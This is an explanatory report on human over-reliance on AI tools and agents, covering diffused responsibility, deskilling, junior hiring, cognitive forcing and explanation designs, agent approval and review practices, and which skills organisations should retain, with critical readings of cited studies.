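Naming one person as legally responsible does not necessarily prevent errors. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas to distinguish the legal duty to repair damage, the moral responsibility for which people face punishment, and the felt sense of responsibility that leads someone to think about consequences in advance. A signature settles who has the legal duty, but an error gets through when nobody feels responsible for thinking about the consequences.

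The article also describes a study of drivers and self-driving cars, which found that the more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take back control. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. The study measured intentions, and driving differs from office work, but a manager can likewise accept responsibility for an AI agent's work without planning to look at it.

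Penn State reports an experiment in which people completed a writing task by hand, in collaboration with AI, or by copying and pasting its answers. Copying and pasting reduced people's feeling that the work was theirs by nearly 20%. The experiment took less than half an hour and did not test whether people who felt less ownership also checked the work less.

AI agents can make it even harder to tell who is responsible. One employee may set the goal, another may approve the agent's actions, and a third may receive the finished work. The approver may have seen only a file name and a button, even though the approvals make it look as though a person agreed to each step. For example, an agent might pay a disputed invoice after the first employee set a goal that didn't mention disputes and the second approved a payment that looked normal. The third would then see a correct total.

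### A map of imagined risks

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, August 2026) attempts to list what can go wrong when AI agents enter the workplace. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-4o mini, descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. For each task, they asked it for up to five scenarios in which an agent might cause harm, and they collected 8,356 scenarios in total.

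The model had instructions to consider the technology, how people work with it and the wider effects. Forty-five workers then rated scenarios from their own occupations, which averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. They covered only about 100 different scenarios, because several people rated the same ones. A second language model rated the rest.

| Type of risk | Share of scenarios | Share in which the agent assists a person | Share in which it replaces the person |
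|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads data, advises wrongly or acts wrongly | 30.6% | 69% | 31% |
| Workers lose skill or stop exercising oversight | 21.3% | 97% | 3% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 17% | 83% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 9% | 91% |

La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares describe their collection of scenarios and do not estimate how often the risks occur. The shares may also reflect the wording of the instructions, which included a framework that mentioned over-reliance. A language model that has been told agents can encourage over-reliance is likely to mention it in its answers.

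The collection is more useful as a checklist. Most of its scenarios about lost skill concern people who stop questioning the agent's output, rather than people who forget how to do the task. The pattern in the table also makes sense regardless of the percentages, because a worker who uses an agent as an assistant can lose skill or oversight, whereas a fully automated process has no such worker and its failures fall on the organisation. Keeping a person in the process can therefore replace risks to the organisation with the risk of lost skill or oversight.

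La Malfa and colleagues also used 222 recorded workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study of agents to design their categories. These cases show that some of the risks are real. But incident databases are bad at capturing gradual losses, such as a reviewer reading less carefully over time, because no single event prompts a report.

### Will there be enough experts later?

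Organisations need people who can recognise an invented court quotation, and most of those people learned their field as juniors. AI could reduce the supply of such people if firms hire fewer beginners, or if the beginners they hire learn less, as participants did in some of the experiments on learning.

The main evidence on hiring is from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement...*, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. One would expect a gap concentrated among the youngest workers if firms were using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners.

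Employment figures do not prove that AI reduced hiring, because nobody randomly assigned AI to occupations. Many of the most exposed jobs are in software and other office work, where firms may also have cut hiring for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or over-recruitment during the pandemic. The figures also do not show how many trainees firms have stopped taking on, or how many of those trainees would have become experts.

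Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for young workers explains at least part of the decline.

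Even a real fall in junior hiring would take years to cause a shortage. For example, a profession might have 100 experts, of whom 5% leave each year. It takes on 20 juniors a year, and one in four becomes an expert after eight years, so five new experts replace the five who leave. If the profession cuts its intake to 16 a year, the number of experts stays at 100 for eight years. Then only four juniors become experts each year, so the number falls to about 92 after another ten years and eventually settles at 80.

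He and colleagues point out that the cost of undeveloped skills appears later, or falls mainly on workers instead of the managers who decide to adopt AI. The delay makes the problem easy to ignore. A firm can also hope to hire experts whom its competitors have trained, which may work for one firm but cannot work if every firm does it.

The example leaves out ways the profession could adapt. It could promote one junior in three instead of one in four, which would more than make up for the smaller intake if the extra people were good enough. It might also need fewer experts if AI takes over much of their work. But if the profession keeps experts mainly to catch the AI's rare mistakes, it cannot judge how many experts it needs from its ordinary workload.

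AI might also train juniors faster. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, some trainees had AI help for their first 15 diagnoses and none for the next 15. They got 87.7% of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI help. The AI marked the suspicious spot and showed the features behind its estimate, but trainees could still see the scan and had to make the diagnosis themselves. A junior who receives a finished report from an agent gets much less of this practice.

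But the experiment lasted only 30 scans, and becoming a radiologist takes years. It shows that AI can help beginners learn a narrow skill, which weakens the claim that AI must cut off the supply of experts. We don't know whether AI speeds up the rest of their training, and firms can find out only if they keep hiring juniors.

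## Which changes to the tool itself reduce over-reliance?

Some designs reduce over-reliance, but they often slow people down or lead them to also reject more correct answers. The best-known designs make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, but otherwise tend to make people more trusting. Researchers have tested these designs mainly on single answers and short tasks, so there is much less evidence on whether they help people supervise an agent.

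### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they see or accept its answer. In medicine, checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of the idea with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI's suggestions were right about three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate.

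Participants used designs chosen at random from six. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three used cognitive forcing: participants had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The sixth had no AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

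| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other questions was about 72% when people saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. So under-reliance probably rose enough to cancel most of the gain. On the full task, which also required choosing the best substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

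The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show whether making your own choice first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, and their trust in it at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant, although participants found the forcing designs more complex. The conclusion relies on a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted a system less did better when the AI was wrong. People who distrust AI would presumably reject more of its advice whatever the design, so an effective design need not be unpopular.

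They also found that who benefited from forcing depended on the measure. Forcing significantly helped people who enjoy hard thinking on the full task, but not those who don't. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient.

### The price of a delay

A fixed delay costs the same whether the tool is right or wrong. Suppose a tool delays every answer by 30 seconds, and this lowers over-reliance from 64% to 48%, as the forcing designs did on average. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the delay prevents

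0.25 × (0.64 − 0.48) = 0.04

accepted errors per answer, or one in every 25 answers, at a cost of 12.5 minutes of waiting. If only 1% are wrong, it prevents one in every 625 answers, which takes more than five hours of waiting. A design that does well in an experiment with an unreliable AI can therefore be poor value in a tool that usually works.

Slowing down only the people or decisions that need it would take less time than slowing down everyone. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a later system from the same Harvard group that uses probe questions to estimate how much someone relies on the AI and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily.

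### Cognitive forcing with language models

Users of a language model often have to judge a plan or a long draft instead of a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan. Each of the 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

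No set of questions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with having no questions, although the abstract describes the questions about assumptions as the most effective at reducing it. The group given those questions did over-rely least, but its only significant advantage was over the "what if" group, which over-relied most. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

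The paper's regression contradicts its raw averages, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the regression, the assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate verdict than the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45), and people did better on the drafts with errors. The raw averages show the opposite in both cases. The researchers may have reversed the coding of the outcome, in which case the regression would support the questions about assumptions.

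A gentler kind of forcing withholds only some of the AI's functions. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week and then judge eight AI-written passages without help. In one group, the assistant would discuss the topic but not write any text until the person's draft contained a position and an argument for it.

| | No AI | Full chatbot from the start | Text writing unlocked by a draft |
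|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 |

The lock led people to copy less and put more effort into writing, and it did not significantly lengthen the session. They reported no more frustration than people with the full chatbot, but they were no better at judging the passages. Across all the groups, participants spotted only about half of the flawed ones.

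Su and colleagues suggest that early effort helped people understand the topic better, so they could judge the passages faster. If so, the people who wrote without AI should have been fast too, but they took 21 minutes. Those who had worked harder on the essay may instead have wanted to finish.

For another group, the same lock opened on a timer, regardless of what they had written. They copied about as little (25%), which suggests that the delay, or the guidance available during it, mattered more than having to write an argument. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited that group separately, and a software fault left 14 of its 94 members without their scheduled unlock.

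Forcing has also failed in some studies. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. If a prompt appears on every case, users may tire of it and click through, as they can with approval requests.

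### When explanations help

An explanation can help people find a flaw in an answer, but checking the reasoning takes effort, and many readers instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If an agent writes that an invoice is payable "because the supplier's agreed terms have passed", the bookkeeper still doesn't know whether the agent looked up the terms. With a link to the right line of the contract, she could check them in seconds.

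Much of the disagreement between experiments may come from how easily people could check the answers. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not verify the answers. Both the model's reasoning and its after-the-fact explanations made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only two-sided ("dual") explanations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

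*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations worked much better in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test.

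| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Only people who saw the language model's explanations scored higher than that, and everyone else would have done better by accepting every AI answer. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to test an argument, so an explanation can make checking much easier. Even so, the people who saw these explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

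Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also found a benefit. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

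Part of the 7.2-point difference may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The estimate is also imprecise (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. Still, radiologists can check each step against the scan and their own knowledge, which a layperson could not do.

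Links to sources also let people check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that these links reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants in that research clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, so seeing the sources' names may have been enough to help people judge the answers. In ordinary use, a respectable-looking reference can be false, as happened in Deloitte's report.

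### Showing uncertainty

A tool could also show users how likely each of its answers is to be right. If those probabilities are accurate, users can save their effort for the doubtful cases. In the LSAT experiment, however, people who saw the AI's probabilities did not become more accurate. They recovered from more of its wrong answers than people who saw the answers alone, but they also accepted fewer of the right ones. Seeing the probabilities seems to have made them more suspicious of the AI's answers in general, without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

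*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other research. Marking uncertain words or removing the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often took more time and did not consistently help people rely on the AI when they should. It also cites one laboratory study in which highlighting by confidence helped users catch errors, and another in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen was effective. Ibrahim and colleagues propose disclaimers and an opening statement of the system's goals and limits. These take the user almost no effort, but they are the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

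A warning about the particular case may be more useful than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was based on the average judgement of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

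This is one of the more encouraging results, because the physicians were trained in using AI and the errors mattered clinically. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the result does not show how much each one helped, and the overall score does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that all the models share, and Spiro found that models' forecasting errors were strongly correlated. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could make a physician less careful than having no light.

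### Hints and feedback on one's own habits

Hints prevented most of the harm to learning in the Turkish mathematics trial, but complete solutions may be better for helping people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw a complete solution, which gave them more to check.

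Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, note that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. Learners can also get the answer from another chatbot. The researchers therefore had their assistant give guidance by default and a complete answer only on request, and tried to change how often people asked for complete answers. Their 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test without AI.

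Some participants received feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skill. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result and 1 if they had requested the full answer. A third group received both the feedback and the points. One comparison group used the assistant without either feature, and another had no AI.

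With feedback, people requested the full answer on about 12% of practice problems, compared with 16% without it, and scored roughly 65% on the final test, compared with 60%. The researchers treat both differences as statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06. The results are promising but need repeating.

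The points did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. They did reduce overall use of the assistant, so people may have given up useful guidance along with the answers. A company that rewards staff for using less AI could get the same result.

The assistant's default of giving full answers only on request may have mattered as much as the feedback. People with the assistant alone did not score significantly worse on the test than people without AI, and fewer than 40% of them ever requested a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, where answers were easy to get, 61% used the assistant mainly to get them. Asking explicitly takes very little effort for someone who really wants the answer.

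### Designs for supervising agents

Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of ways to support people who oversee agents. Much of it draws on research about other kinds of AI or automation, so the evidence for a design may not apply to agents.

One proposal is for users to record their own view before they see the agent's. This is practical for a yes-or-no decision, but a bookkeeper who worked out which of 40 invoices to pay would have done most of the agent's job. She could instead write down a rough expectation, such as "about 30 payments, and nothing to the supplier who sent damaged goods". If the agent then proposes 40 payments, she will know something is wrong. A newcomer with no idea what to expect would get little from this.

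Another change is to have users review a completed batch of work instead of approving each step. For example, an agent paying suppliers would prepare all the payments, show them together and wait before sending them. The user could then easily notice two payments of the same amount to one supplier, which might be an hour apart if each had its own approval request. However, an early mistake can spoil the whole batch before anyone sees it, and batches have to end before any step that the user cannot undo. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than individual actions, which suggests that people engage more with larger units of work but does not show that they catch more errors.

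Agents could also ask for confirmation only before consequential actions. This would reduce the number of requests but probably would not be enough alone, because most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted dangerous command even early in a session. Each request also needs to show what is at stake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering a choice between alternatives instead of a single button to accept or reject.

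The agent, or whoever configures it, also has to identify which actions are consequential. Deleting a database is obviously consequential, but paying for damaged goods looks like any other payment. A rule that required confirmation only for payments above $10,000 would miss a disputed $500 bill.

Asking clarifying questions before the agent acts can resolve some of these doubts if the user knows the answers, but the agent's work still needs checking afterwards.

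The inventory contains several other changes to the tool. The table separates those with some relevant test from those that are still proposals.

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user decides whether and when to see the AI's answer | Tested on single answers as one of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment |
| The tool asks what an approval assumes | Tested on AI plans for writing tasks, with mixed results |
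| The tool plants known errors to see whether the user notices | Anthropic's test used this to measure inattention, not to reduce it |
| The tool tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | Proposal based on research into other systems |
| The tool tracks whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal |
| The tool tracks whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as the user tires | New proposal |

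The last three would require software that monitors how employees work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The data could also stop measuring attention once people know about the monitoring, because a reviewer who has to spend two minutes on each request can leave the window open and read something else.

### The freedom to delegate

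Designing a tool to make every user think means treating a busy expert like a struggling student. An adult may reasonably want a finished spreadsheet without learning how to make one. People hand their tax returns to accountants and their cars to mechanics, and few would want to be made to attempt the work themselves first. Maier and colleagues accept that handing work over is not harmful in itself and can free people to think about something else.

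This objection is strong when users know how reliable the tool is and suffer the consequences of its mistakes themselves, but weaker when someone else does. A patient has good reason to want a physician to think before accepting the tool's diagnosis, even if the physician would prefer not to.

People may also not realise what they are giving up. In the Turkish trial, students who used the ordinary chatbot did not recognise that they had learned less. Giving people feedback like Maier and colleagues' respects their freedom more than a lock does, because they get the relevant information and can still get the answer with one request.

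AI companies have mostly let users decide whether to use features that discourage over-reliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer learning modes that guide people with questions, but users can still get quick answers from the ordinary chatbot. The people most at risk may be the least likely to choose the slower mode. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who had less confidence in their ability and enjoyed hard thinking less asked for full answers more often. Chatbot providers also tell users to check important information, but Mitchell and colleagues object that this makes users responsible for checking without giving them the means to do it.

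Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid friction. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that consumers typically abandon systems that demand thought, even when the thinking improves their decisions. The experiments can't rule this out. Su and colleagues' participants did not find the lock more frustrating, but they were paid $30 for the session and could not paste text from another chatbot, whereas a paying customer can switch to a competitor in seconds.

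User ratings are a poor guide to which friction to keep, since people rated the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions associated with less over-reliance. Riva thinks professionals in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law may be more willing to accept friction. Their employers may be more willing still, because they bear the consequences of mistakes but don't experience the delay themselves.

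## Which skills should an organisation keep, and how?

An organisation can let some skills lapse, because practice takes time and human checking can make results worse once AI is much better than people at a task. It should keep the skills people need to take over when the tool fails, catch its errors, tell it what they want or learn something harder. Aviation has the longest experience of maintaining such skills. One study of airline pilots suggests that their thinking skills fade sooner than their manual flying skills. EU law will require competent people to oversee high-risk AI, but not before December 2027.

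### When human checking adds little

Few accountants today could add a long column of figures as fast as a clerk in 1950, and this does their clients no harm. AI may soon make the same true of much more expert work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

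The trend is more certain than the horizons measured in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

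When a model completes a 27-hour task only half the time, somebody has to check whether each attempt succeeded. A program can often do this for code, but not for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may not last.

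Ordinary work may also be harder for AI than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's criticism applies to the extrapolations and does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

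As a tool improves, a checker has less room to help. By the formula from the first section, with accuracy *a*, over-reliance *o* and under-reliance *u*, a person improves on the tool only if *u* stays below

(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) ÷ *a*.

The table shows this limit for someone who catches half of the tool's errors and corrects every error they catch.

| Tool's accuracy | Right answers the person can wrongly overrule before doing net harm |
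|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

Very few people could meet the last of these limits. People do less damage if they send doubtful answers for a closer look instead of overruling them, because a false alarm then takes up time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

Experiments on people working with AI mostly support the objection. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become stronger at many more tasks.

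People may add a lot by describing a problem to an AI tool, even when they add nothing by checking its answer. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about two points higher than those with their usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but experts had written up each case with the relevant findings and the researchers had refined the prompt. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did much worse when members of the public described symptoms to them than when they were given a full written scenario.

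In a newer METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave people an older or a newer model and eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study measured how much a better model helped people, but it did not test whether the model needed their help.

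Mitchell and colleagues respond to two further versions of the objection. The first is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Their response is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Their response is that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated. That is a good reason to keep oversight now, but not to keep it for every task or forever.

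When a tool is far more accurate than its reviewers and a program can test its output, an organisation would do better to examine a sample closely than to review every item, though it still needs someone with the skill to examine that sample.

### Four tests for keeping a skill

A skill is worth keeping if people need it to do the work when the tool fails, to detect the tool's errors, to tell the tool what they want, or to learn something further. The table applies these tests to typing up a recorded meeting and deciding which supplier invoices a firm should pay.

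| Do people need the skill... | Typing up a recorded meeting | Deciding which invoices to pay |
|---|---|---|
| if the tool fails? | Hardly: anyone can play the recording and type slowly | Yes: suppliers still expect their money |
| to detect errors? | No: anyone who attended can notice a wrong name or figure | Yes: a disputed bill looks like any other bill |
| to state what they want? | No: "transcribe this" is enough | Yes: the newcomer's short instruction paid 40 invoices instead of 29 |
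| to learn something further? | No: little else depends on fast typing | Yes: it prepares a clerk to negotiate terms and recognise fraud |

The firm can let fast typing lapse but should keep people who understand its invoices. But it should be careful about what it gives up. The secretary who used to write the minutes also decided which parts of the meeting mattered, and a tool that transcribes and summarises takes over both jobs. Deciding what mattered passes at least two of the tests, because someone has to tell the tool what the minutes are for and notice when the summary leaves out an objection that nearly ended the project.

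The tests also indicate how many people need the skill and how good they must be at it. To get through a week without the tool, the accounts department needs several people who can process invoices at a reasonable speed. To find errors in a sample, it may need only one or two, and they can be slow. People can often recognise bad work that they could not have done well themselves, as an editor can with a novel. Practising a skill in order to learn something further matters mostly for juniors, so a firm might have trainees do work by hand that it would not ask of senior staff.

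Almost any skill passes the first test if one imagines a bad enough failure, so it helps to estimate how likely the failure is and how much it would cost. Suppose a clerk practises for two hours a month at $40 an hour, or $960 a year. A long outage would cost the firm $50,000 if nobody could do the work and $10,000 if the clerk could. If the chance of such an outage is 5% a year, the practice saves an average of $2,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 1%, it saves only $400, and the firm would need another reason to pay for it. A second AI tool might be cheaper insurance, provided it doesn't depend on the same supplier or data centre.

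The other tests are harder to quantify because they depend on the quality of the tool, which changes. A firm that decided in 2024 to have staff check every translation might reasonably decide otherwise now. Letting a skill go is harder to reverse than keeping it for another year, so it makes sense to wait for evidence that the tool is reliable on the firm's own work before letting the skill go.

### Keeping people in practice

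Mitchell and colleagues list measures that organisations could adopt, and recommend combining several. They point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so these should keep working when it slips. But they did not test any of the measures, and the best evidence comes from older research on other kinds of work.

**Regular work without AI** keeps a skill in use. Arthur and colleagues, in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), combined earlier experiments and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Most of these people had recently learned a task for an experiment, so experts may well forget more slowly. An accounts department could have each clerk process a small batch by hand every month before seeing the agent's results.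 The employer would also see how well each clerk works unaided. The batch should include difficult old cases with known answers, because people usually have to take over when something out of the ordinary has happened.

**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It gives them a rest from monitoring and refreshes their understanding of the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People in a flight simulation watched an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks, and missed most of its failures. Some of them then took over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. The intervention takes little time and had a clear benefit, although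 the experiment did not show whether the benefit lasts beyond the session. Evidence from the colonoscopy studies is less clear. Doctors in both Poland and Japan alternated between working with and without AI, but detection without it fell only in Poland.

**Planted errors** show whether a reviewer is still checking. Airport security has used them for years. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. Planted errors may also help people notice real ones by making errors less rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people doing a simplified baggage search missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. For a reviewer who checks 20 entries a day at a 1% error rate, one planted error a day would raise the rate to nearly 6%.

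**Separating the reviewer from those who gain by approval** removes an incentive to overlook problems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not also benefit from its output. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, gives good evidence that such incentives matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so independence may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment also concerned auditors who knew the truth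 and misreported it, whereas an independent reviewer who has lost the skill would make honest mistakes.

**Requiring people to justify decisions** gives them a reason to think before they decide, which Lindebaum and colleagues expect to strengthen managers' judgement. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues found no benefit from imposing accountability, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Requiring written reasons may therefore do little for people who don't feel responsible for the decision.

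Each measure costs something, and staff can defeat most of them without meaning to.

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Slower work | People practise only easy cases, or use AI anyway to save time |
| Rotation | Handovers, and less time for anyone to specialise | Nobody follows a long task from beginning to end |
| Planted errors | Someone has to invent them and remove them afterwards | Reviewers learn what planted errors look like, or one reaches a customer |
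| Separate reviewer | Another person's time | The reviewer knows too little about the work to object |
| Justifying decisions | Time to write and read the reasons | A language model writes the justification |

Individual employees' scores on practice tests and planted errors are usually too imprecise to use in deciding pay or dismissal. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, a rough 95% interval for their true detection rate runs from 28% to 72%. A reviewer who fears for their job can also raise their score by rejecting far more entries, most of them correct. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a change of task or retraining. An employer could also combine the results for a whole team, which would reduce both the imprecision and the fear. Detailed records carry risks even when nobody is scoring staff. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026)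 note in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that audit logs make people more accountable but create privacy risks.

### What airlines do about manual flying

Airline pilots have supervised automated systems for decades, so studies of them can show which skills survive. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

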